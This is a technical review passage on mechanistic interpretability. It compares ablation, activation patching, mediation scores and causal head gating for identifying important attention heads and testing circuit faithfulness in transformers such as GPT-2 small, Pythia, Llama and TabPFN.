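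The average indirect effect still identifies heads that matter in larger models. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues' *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing patterns such as AAABAAA. It mostly estimated the effect by attribution patching. Removing the top 12.5% of heads by this score lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. The study also ranked heads by how consistently their outputs represented the abstract pattern across languages, symbols and answer formats. Removing the top heads in this ranking lowered accuracy by at most 21 points more than removing random ones. The models' answers therefore seem to depend most on heads other than those that best represent the pattern.

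The function-vector group may itself contain heads that work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on two kinds of task, in which they had to infer a rule from four examples and label a pair of numbers A or B. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the right label, and others, called cancellers, opposed it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one of them, the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one changed as follows:

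| Heads removed | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 |
| All 14 | 0.00 |

The joint effect of these 14 heads would suggest that they do nothing. The role of the six cancellers also depended on the task. When the model had to give antonyms, removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so they supported the right answer in that task.

This is limited evidence about function vectors for two reasons. The intact models got only 55–61% of the labels right, barely better than guessing, so the heads may behave differently on tasks the models can do well. Wang also selected heads by their direct contribution to the logits, whereas Todd and colleagues keep only the heads with the highest positive average indirect effects, which would tend to exclude cancellers.

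### What a function vector leaves out

Inserting a function vector shows that it can trigger a task, but not how the model carries the task out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested what happens downstream in Gemma 2-2B, using abstract rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model got 1% right, and adding the vector raised this to 86%. With nine heads that normally read out the answer also zeroed, the vector raised accuracy only to 13%. These tests used a vector multiplied by 25, so they don't measure how much it contributes at its normal strength.

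The upstream steps are also unclear. Yin and Steinhardt removed whole heads, which doesn't show whether induction heads pass anything to function-vector heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) confirmed that function-vector heads matter for tasks that go beyond copying, but reported that ablating only two previous token heads brought an ordinarily trained model's accuracy close to zero. Since induction heads also depend on previous token heads, the two explanations may share their early steps. Path patching from the previous token heads to the induction heads and to the function-vector heads would test this.

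Changes during training also suggest a connection between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads combine induction with something else, but that fits poorly with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. However, both scores measure a head's behaviour rather than its internal mechanism, so they could change in this way even if the head learned the second job independently of the first.

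### Whether the effect is enough

An engineer who only wants to prune a model mostly does not need to know what role each head plays. They need to know how well the model performs without certain heads, and an ablation measures this if it removes the heads together and uses text like the text the model will be used on. Knowing that head 10.7 suppresses copying adds nothing to that measurement.

The choice of text still matters a great deal. Pruning on indirect object identification would remove head 10.7, while pruning on web text would keep it. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) removed heads and MLPs from OPT-66B in order of their importance to in-context learning, and examined whether different tasks share the same unimportant heads. Pruning for general use requires that check, which can be done without knowing what any head does. Pruning does require the sign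 of each effect, though. Wang also took the 20 heads with the largest effects in each of the three models, regardless of sign. For one type of rule, these lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the other, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

A head's measured effect can predict its effect on new prompts as long as they resemble the old ones. Wang assigned heads to the two groups on one set of prompts, and the groups' effects had the expected sign on 500 new prompts in every combination of model and task. The same labels failed on antonyms, where the effects reversed. Measuring an effect on one task does not show whether it will reverse on another, and finding a reversal by measuring again requires knowing in advance which task to test.

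Knowing a head's mechanism can help predict when its effect will reverse. Copy suppression implies that head 10.7 should help when earlier layers wrongly predict a repeated word and hurt when the repetition is correct. This fits its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it opposes the correct continuation more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. For the canceller with the strongest negative contribution in each setting, Wang found that shuffling the content the head read, while keeping its attention fixed, removed 52–83% of that contribution. The suppression therefore depends on what the head reads, but no rule yet predicts on which tasks it will become support.

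## Ablation and mediation scores compared on the same heads

Ablation and mediation can disagree about a head because they measure different things. They can also appear to agree or disagree because the researchers changed something else between measurements, such as the prompts, the token positions, the way they scored the answer, or the number of heads they altered at once. Several recent studies used both methods on the same heads, but few kept all of these fixed.

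### Heads chosen by mediation and then removed

Researchers often choose heads by mediation and then check the choice by ablation. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, testing Llama3-70B on simple abstract rules. Each prompt gives two complete examples of a rule and an incomplete third, all made of random words. In "cat dog cat, sun map sun, pen cup", the rule is ABA and the answer is "pen". The model answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

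Yang and colleagues expected to find three kinds of head. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, would record each word's role (A or B) in its example. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, would predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads, in later layers, would look up the word that has that role. To find the first two kinds, they patched in outputs from prompts like "dog cat cat, map sun sun, cup pen", which follows the rule ABB. The answer to both this prompt and the first one is "pen", but patching in the output of a head that carries the rule should move the first prompt's answer towards "cup". A head that only carried the second prompt's answer could not have this effect. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule and swapped the two words in the last example.

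They scored the heads on 20 prompts, then ablated them in order of score on 20 others. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. As a control, they swapped each head on the ablation list for the lowest-scoring head in the same layer, and then had to ablate almost every head in the model to lower the probability as much.

Yang and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of head are both sufficient and necessary for the task. The control rules out the number of heads and their layers as explanations, but it compares the best heads with the worst, so the difference is probably larger than a comparison with random heads would show. The experiment removed heads in groups, so it doesn't show that any single head is necessary. It also doesn't show that the heads are specific to abstract rules. The scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.82 with the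 average indirect effect used to find function vectors, and at only 0.13 with the usual induction score, so many of these heads probably matter for other tasks too.

Other researchers use the methods in the opposite order. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer with 16 heads that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. It uses zero ablation to find important heads, then path patching to trace the connections between them. Ablation could miss a head that has a backup, and that head would then be left out of the path patching. The risk seems modest in this model, because 12 of the 16 heads had a clear effect when removed alone, but it would be greater in a large language model.

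### Causal and representational rankings

Pinier and colleagues tested more criteria for choosing heads. They ranked heads by patching effect and by how consistently they represented an abstract pattern, but also by how closely their outputs resembled human brain activity, recorded electrically while people completed the same patterns. They also ranked heads by whether they attended to the repeated symbols in a pattern or to the symbol that occurs only once. They then took 17 models and zeroed the heads in the order given by each ranking.

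| Heads ranked by | Greatest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Consistency in representing the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the symbol that occurs once | At most 0.3 points | – |

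Patching effects predicted the damage from ablation much better than the other rankings did. Similarity to brain activity had almost no correlation with patching effect (0.017 on average). Mediation and ablation therefore largely agree here, and the main disagreement is between causal and representational criteria.

The most surprising row of the table is the last, which covers heads that attend to the symbol that occurs once. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. The symbol that occurs once is the right answer in five of the eight patterns, so a head can attend to the answer on most patterns without the model depending on it.

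Removing heads with large patching effects probably did some general damage to the model. In the same model, removing the top 125 of 5,120 heads lowered accuracy to below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options, and removing 800 lowered it to zero. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped choosing from the options. The random control sets had the same number of heads but a different distribution over layers, so the depth of the heads may explain part of the difference.

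### Causal Head Gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts every head in a model together instead of removing heads in order. It multiplies the output of each head $h$, before the output matrix, by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a gate of 0 is zero ablation, and anything between weakens the head. Gradient descent adjusts the gates, but not the model's weights, to make the correct text in a dataset as likely as possible. It therefore closes the gates of heads that make this text less likely and keeps open the gates of heads that make it more likely.

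A gate near 1 is ambiguous, however. The model may need that head, or the head may have no effect, in which case nothing pushes its gate down. Nam and colleagues distinguish these cases with three fits:

1. Fit the gates without any extra push, to get a common starting point.
2. From that point, fit them again with a weak push towards 1, which gives $G^+$.
3. From the same point, fit them again with a weak push towards 0, which gives $G^-$.

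All three fits minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $y$ is the right text for prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ is zero in the first fit, positive in the second and negative in the third. The function $\sigma^{-1}(g) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}$ increases with the gate, and Nam and colleagues clip it so that the push cannot outweigh the task. Only heads with little effect on the task should follow the push in both directions.

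| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

The paper elsewhere gives the irrelevance score as $G^-(1-G^+)$, which must be a mistake. A head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$ is clearly irrelevant, but its score is 0.01 by that formula and 0.81 by the one in the table.

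Gating has two practical advantages over mediation. It needs no matched prompts, so it works on material for which counterfactual versions are hard to write, such as varied mathematics problems with long solutions. It also learns only one number per head, so fitting takes minutes even for a model with billions of parameters.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax and common-sense questions, compared with 52.6% for mathematics. As a check, they started from $G^+$ and switched heads on and off. Turning off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the right text, turning off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and turning off interfering heads raised it. This mostly confirms that the fitting worked, since the gates were fitted to maximise the same log-probability.

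### Labels that change between runs

Because the fit adjusts all the gates together, a head's label depends on the state of the other heads. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, a push towards 0 can close one of their gates but not both. One head is then labelled facilitating and the other irrelevant, and which head gets which label may depend on the random seed.

Nam and colleagues repeated every fit with ten seeds, and the labels changed a great deal. The table gives the range across the four models.

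| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

The labels are still more consistent across runs than they would be by chance. In a typical run, 25.6% of heads were facilitating for syntax. If each run had picked that many at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating at least once in ten runs, but Nam and colleagues found 68–73%. For mathematics, random choice would have made fewer than 1% of heads facilitating in all ten runs, but at least 18% were.

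Nam and colleagues take the variation as evidence that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task. Two runs that keep different heads and perform equally well do show that both groups are sufficient, but not that the intact model uses both. Fitting the gates can find a combination of heads that works only after others have been turned off, much as an optimal ablation might activate a mechanism the model did not previously use. Because the figures for interfering heads are low, a single run is weak evidence that a head is harmful.

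### Whether mediation is precise and gating is sensitive

Nam and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. In their account, mediation is precise, meaning that the heads it finds do matter, but it misses many others that matter too. Gating is sensitive, meaning that it finds most of the heads that matter, but it also picks out some that don't. If they are right, heads found by mediation should have high facilitation scores.

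They tested this prediction in the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They repeated the search for function-vector heads on six tasks and selected heads whose average indirect effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. They also repeated Yang and colleagues' search for the three kinds of symbolic reasoning head. To allow for variation between runs, they fitted the gates 10 times for each function-vector task and 20 times for each symbolic one, and took each head's highest facilitation score.

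The heads found by mediation scored significantly higher on average than the rest, both for function vectors ($t(23.05) = 8.52$) and for symbolic reasoning ($t(53.77) = 11.18$). This is good evidence that the two methods are related, but it doesn't establish which is precise and which is sensitive.

Precision is the share of selected heads that matter, and sensitivity is the share of heads that matter that a method selects. Calculating either requires knowing which heads matter, and the overlap between two methods doesn't show this. Suppose mediation selects 20 heads and gating selects 600, with 19 in common. If gating's selection is correct, mediation has a precision of 95% but misses 581 heads. If mediation's selection is correct, gating has a sensitivity of 95% but wrongly selects 581 heads.

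Some of the contrast also comes from the choice of cut-offs. A threshold of three standard deviations selects few heads whatever the method, while taking the highest of 10 or 20 scores makes it easy for a head to qualify as facilitating. In the earlier experiments, most heads reached a score of 0.5 in at least one of ten runs. The function-vector search also uses denoising, which may partly explain mediation's low sensitivity here, and a noising experiment might find more heads.

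Mediation may also be less precise than Nam and colleagues suggest. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) considers prompts whose examples contradict one another. Suppose an early head detects the contradiction and a later one resolves it. Patching in the early head's output from a prompt without the contradiction leaves the later head nothing to resolve, so the answer recovers. The paper calls this a systematic false positive, and uses direct contributions to the logits to find the heads that resolve the contradiction. But the early head does mediate the contradiction's effect, so it is a false positive only if the researcher is looking for the heads that resolve the contradiction. The paper gives no rate for such errors.

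The two methods also measure different things. Gating marks any head that helps produce the right text, including heads that process the question's format. The prompts in a matched pair share that format by design, so mediation should give such heads low scores. Many of the additional heads that gating marks may therefore be correct by its broader criterion. To settle the claim, a researcher could use new prompts and ablate the heads on which the methods disagree, both individually and together with possible backup heads.

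### Gates that separate two versions of a task

A variant called contrastive gating narrows the question. Nam and colleagues take two versions of a task and fit one set of gates that preserves performance on one version while destroying it on the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

They used the six function-vector tasks in two formats. In one, the model had to infer the task from ten examples, and in the other it received an instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

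When the gates suppressed learning from examples, accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero with examples but usually stayed well above zero with instructions. Suppressing the use of instructions had roughly the opposite effect. The separation was often incomplete. On the task of turning singular nouns into plurals, suppressing instructions lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions and only to 92% with examples. Suppressing examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. Performance with instructions held up on three of the six tasks when examples were suppressed, and performance with examples held up on four of the six when instructions were suppressed.

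The results on new tasks show that the gates affect something the tasks share. However, the fit rewards any way of making the answers in one format wrong, including disrupting how the model reads that format's layout. The experiment therefore shows that one can disable the formats separately, at least for some tasks. It does not show that the closed gates belong to the heads that infer the task.

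Nam and colleagues acknowledge that gating shows which heads matter causally, but not why they matter or what they compute. They recommend using it for exploration, alongside mediation and other methods that test a specific hypothesis.

### Removal and recovery of the same effect

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) make the closest comparison of the two methods in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A, and measured how strongly the model preferred "various" to "successful" as its answer, though neither word is correct. They call the change in this preference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150 the count effect, $\Delta$.

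They then measured two things for the same set of heads at the last position. For removal, they zeroed the heads on both prompts and recorded how much of the count effect disappeared. For recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count, and recorded how closely the resulting change $\Gamma$ matched the count effect:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

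They averaged recovery over patching in both directions. Overshooting counts as an error, so if the count effect is 2, recovery is 0.8 whether patching changes the preference by 1.6 or by 2.4.

Measuring both scores against the count effect removes one source of disagreement. If a head adds 5 to the preference on one prompt and 4 on the other, and nothing downstream reacts, zeroing it in a single run changes the preference by 4 or 5, whereas patching it changes the preference by 1. Zeroing it in both runs reduces the difference between the runs by 1, the same as patching. Li and colleagues prove more generally that removal and recovery are equal if the heads' contributions to the logits simply add up, so a gap between the two scores comes from normalisation or from how the rest of the model responds.

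One method chose heads by adding them one at a time to maximise the average of the two scores. The table compares the resulting sets with sets of the same size that a simpler method chose using each head's sensitivity to the count.

| Order of the symbols | Heads in the set | Chosen for both scores: removal / recovery | Chosen for sensitivity: removal / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
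| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

The sets chosen for both scores do slightly better on recovery and slightly worse on removal. In the last three rows, recovery improved by 0.083–0.111 and removal fell by 0.018–0.049, while random sets from the same layers scored below 0.1 on both. The heads that best remove the effect are therefore not quite those that best reproduce it, although both kinds of set do well on both measures. Except in the random order, each count has only one possible prompt, so there is no estimate of how much these differences would vary across other prompts.

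Activation patching is usually used to rank heads by how much each recovers alone. This ranking gave a lower combined score than either method in all four orders. A likely reason is that it doesn't account for how heads work together.

Li and colleagues next tested whether heads chosen on symbolic prompts also matter for ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and said yes or no when asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. It got 77.2% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing eight heads chosen on symbolic yes-or-no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Removing eight heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

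The eight symbolic heads therefore account for nearly a third of the model's advantage over guessing, even though Li and colleagues chose them without any prompts from the language task. But the heads may only help the model write "yes" or "no", which both tasks require, rather than weigh evidence. Li and colleagues accept that their results cannot distinguish these two explanations. Asking for a different pair of answer words in the language task would help to do so.

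Combining removal (necessity) and recovery (sufficiency) scores into one number loses information. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) selects 20 heads by combined necessity and sufficiency. If a researcher adds the two scores, a head under the AND rule (necessary but not sufficient) gets the same total as one under the OR rule (sufficient but not necessary). The study partly compensates with a second search that could find some backup heads. At each step, this search suppresses the head that causes the largest further drop while the heads already chosen stay suppressed.

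Both scores can also be high for a head that every task needs. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured necessity by mean ablation, and recovery by copying heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's medical notes. It subtracted each head's effect on unrelated decisions before ranking the heads, because a ranking of 1,600 heads "always has a top".

### A disagreement about layers in TabPFN

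Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* that the effects of ablating and patching what they call one head peaked at different layers. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from other rows. The part they studied has 18 layers with three heads each. In one test, each row contained three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the model had to predict $y = a \cdot b + c$. The effect of ablating "Head 2" was largest at layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, while the effect of patching it was largest at layer 6, at 0.228.

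However, "Head 2" means the third head in any layer. The third heads in layers 0 and 6, written 0.2 and 6.2 in the notation used for GPT-2, have separate weights and share only that position. So 0.2 ranks highest of the 54 heads under ablation, while 6.2 ties with 13.0 for highest under patching. The difference in ranking is still real, because ablating any other head had only about a fifth of the effect of ablating 0.2.

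The difference in procedure could explain this. In the patching experiment, Gupta and colleagues shifted one input and measured how far each head's normal output restored the prediction. A head whose output is the same before and after the shift would score zero, however much the model depends on it. In addition, head 6.2 receives the results of six earlier layers, so restoring its output also restores part of what those layers computed. Putting head 0.2's output from the shifted table into a normal run would match the ablation more closely.

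The layers with the largest effect also seemed to change with the task. When the model had to square the sum of 50 numbers, the ablation effect of the third heads peaked at layer 16 instead of layer 0. But the two peaks were almost equal, at 0.074 and 0.066, so head 0.2 mattered nearly as much as before. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the change reflects the task's difficulty, but say two artificial tasks are too few to establish this.

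On this second task, restoring 17.1 or 13.2 by patching moved the prediction further from its normal value, giving recoveries of −25.5% and −18.5%. Ranking the heads by absolute score would place both above 5.0, which had the highest positive score, at 13.2%. The percentage also depends on the gap between the normal and disrupted predictions. Shifting ten inputs upwards gave an average gap of 1.81, but replacing 25 inputs with random values gave a gap of only about 0.05, because rises and falls cancelled out. A change of 0.01 in the prediction would count as a recovery of 0.6% in the first case and 20% in the second. Gupta and colleagues therefore discarded the results from random replacement on this task.

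### Disagreement that remains when the procedures match

The two sides of these comparisons usually differed in more than the value that replaced a head's output.

| Study | Patching | Ablation or gating |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One head, at chosen positions; difference between two answers' logits | Groups of heads; probability of the right answer; new prompts |
| Pinier and colleagues | One head, at the last position; probability of the right answer; open-ended questions | Groups of heads, at every position; accuracy; multiple-choice questions |
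| Nam and colleagues | One head; effect of patching between matched prompts | All heads' gates together; log-probability of the right text |
| Gupta and colleagues | One head; share of the prediction restored after shifting inputs | One head; change in the prediction |
| Li and colleagues | A group, at the last position; change in preference between two counts | The same group, position and preference |

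The choice of token position alone can determine the result. When Li and colleagues intervened on the same heads only at the symbol positions, and not at the end of the prompt, removal fell to between 0.001 and 0.059 and recovery to almost exactly zero. A researcher who patched these heads at the end and ablated them only at the symbols would find a complete disagreement caused by the difference in position, not by the methods.

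Changing the prompts can matter as much. Li and colleagues chose sets of eight heads for one order of symbols and tested them on the other orders. Recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where a negative score means that patching produced a worse match than no patching. The change of format in the human comparison is less extreme, but in a separate evaluation Llama-3.1-70B scored 90.0% on open-ended questions and 68.5% on multiple choice, so the two formats make different demands on the model.

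Yang and colleagues and Pinier and colleagues both ranked heads by their individual patching effects but removed them in groups, which limits what the agreement shows. If removing a group does great damage, that shows the ranking found a group the model depends on, but not that each head's patching effect matches its own ablation effect, because removing a group also removes some of the heads' backups.

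A disagreement is more clearly real when all of these choices match. The trade-off that Li and colleagues found is a small example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a low correlation between noising and denoising in GPT-2 small, which is a stronger example because both experiments used the same heads, prompt pairs and measure. Ablation normally runs the rest of the model on the clean prompt, while the search for function vectors and the patching in TabPFN start from the disrupted one. Some of the disagreement between ablation and mediation may therefore be a difference between noising and denoising.

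## Testing whole circuits and choosing a method

Scores for single heads, whether from ablation or mediation, do not show that a set of heads is enough to produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by changing one connection at a time while the rest of GPT-2 small ran normally, so any of those connections might have depended on heads they had not found. They tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it at once and measuring how much more likely the model still was to output "Mary" than "John".

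A researcher could instead run the model on the counterfactual prompt and restore the clean outputs of the circuit's heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that clean information can then spread from the circuit's heads to heads outside it, and those outside heads may help produce the answer. Ablating the outside heads during a clean run prevents this, because the clean information can reach the output only through the circuit.

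### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit $C$ work normally, and let $F(M)$ be the average for the intact model. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the gap between the two is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For their 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

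A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each produce a logit difference of 3 alone, and having both adds nothing. A circuit containing only one group is perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, a researcher removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|, \qquad K \subseteq C$$

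If $K$ is the group in the circuit, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 3. A complete circuit has a small score for every $K$.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains no passengers. For each head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|, \qquad K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

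Every head in the indirect object circuit passed, but the test was easy to pass. Wang and colleagues could choose a different $K$ for each head, and some heads passed despite changing the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness was harder to satisfy. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built to maximize the score. The random subsets and the classes had small scores. The greedy search found subsets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody has explained.

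They also built a naive circuit with 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and a few others. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit, so this measure of faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it was a worse explanation because it was less complete. Tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads easily showed this, although the greedy search did about equally well against both circuits.

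A later result suggests that missing backup heads account for part of such gaps. Gong and colleagues started with a circuit without backup heads and added the heads that conditional co-ablation had found. Their measure of incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure is specific to one experiment. Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any such test: the size of the units, whether to ablate units or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the clean signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

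They then varied the test of the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with means over three-name prompts, and had left each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 87%, as originally reported |
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
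| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate outside heads at every position and spare circuit heads everywhere | Lower |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The change from heads to connections matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. For example, their test left intact any direct connection from the previous token heads to the name movers, although the circuit doesn't include one. When Miller and colleagues removed such connections too, the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does. In an online summary of the work, they put the average at close to 150%.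 Some of the removed connections must have been lowering the logit difference, so the circuit as described is a less accurate copy of the model than the 87% suggests.

A circuit's recovery score depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Prompt by prompt, it recovers 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference on them was close to zero. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

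### Whether a precise question fixes the ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts defines a correct circuit only when the ablation is also specified. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection becomes essential under zero ablation, which removes the positions.

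Earlier researchers had evaluated three search algorithms that relied on resampling by comparing their results with the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit instead and adapted all three to work with connections. All three algorithms then recovered that circuit perfectly.

In the online discussion of this work, a reader objected that there is a correct ablation for any clear enough question. In the reader's example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch needs zero ablation. The reader also doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute.

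The researchers accepted most of this in their reply, since they had meant the same thing when they said that the ablation determines the task. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation over three-name prompts takes that decision as given and tests only the choice between names. But they defended mean ablation. It takes no less compute than resampling, because both overwrite activations, but resampling can push a model towards a particular wrong answer. In their tests of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, the model was right about a third of the time when every component was mean-ablated, as expected from guessing. With resampling it was never right, because the counterfactual athlete always played a different sport.

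Resampling many times and averaging the outputs takes more compute than mean ablation. If $f(c, z)$ is the output with circuit activations $c$ and replacement values $z$, this procedure estimates $\mathbb{E}[f(c, z)]$, while mean ablation gives $f(c, \mathbb{E}[z])$. The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $z$, which a transformer's output generally is not.

I think the reader is right that a precise question settles the largest choices.

 

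Zero ablation is unsuitable for studying how the model chooses between two names, and if the claim is about connections, the test needs to ablate connections. Knowing the question doesn't determine whether to average the inputs or the outputs, or how to combine prompts, so a faithfulness score still needs to be reported with the procedure used to compute it.

### When removing every head does less harm

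A researcher can also reverse the test by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If the circuit contains most of what the model uses, one would expect ablating all the model's heads to do at least as much damage as ablating the circuit alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it did less damage in GPT-2 small, using values resampled from 1,000 three-name prompts.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
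|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The losses from ablating the two groups separately add up to 6.19, which is about 2.5 more than the loss from ablating them together, so the interaction between them is about −2.5.

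The architecture explains why removing every head is not the worst case. At the final "to", the residual stream starts out the same on both prompts because the word and its position are the same. If every head's output is replaced with its output on the three-name prompt, every MLP also receives the same input as on that prompt, so the model's final output must be the same. The three-name prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so little in it would lead the model to favour either name. Removing only the circuit leaves 118 heads that still read the real names, and without the circuit they push the model towards John.

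*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) had reported the same pattern after removing connections, both in this circuit and in one that GPT-2 small uses to complete year ranges. The pattern appeared when the removed connections were given values from counterfactual prompts, but not when they were set to zero. This fits this explanation, because zeroing everything does not reproduce any normal run.

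The result complicates any reading of faithfulness as the share of a behaviour that a circuit contains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use a common version of that share:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. With the figures above, the circuit scores (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 61%, and the other 118 heads score (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68, or −29%. The two scores sum to 32%, so neither can be a share of a fixed total. The 61% measures how well the circuit works when the other heads behave as if they were reading a three-name prompt. The remaining 39% is not what those heads would contribute without the circuit.

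### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the usual requirements into hypothesis tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were compiled from programs, and the other four came from trained models: the indirect object circuit, the year-range circuit, one for induction, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions. The three strictest tests were:

- *Equivalence:* on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher.
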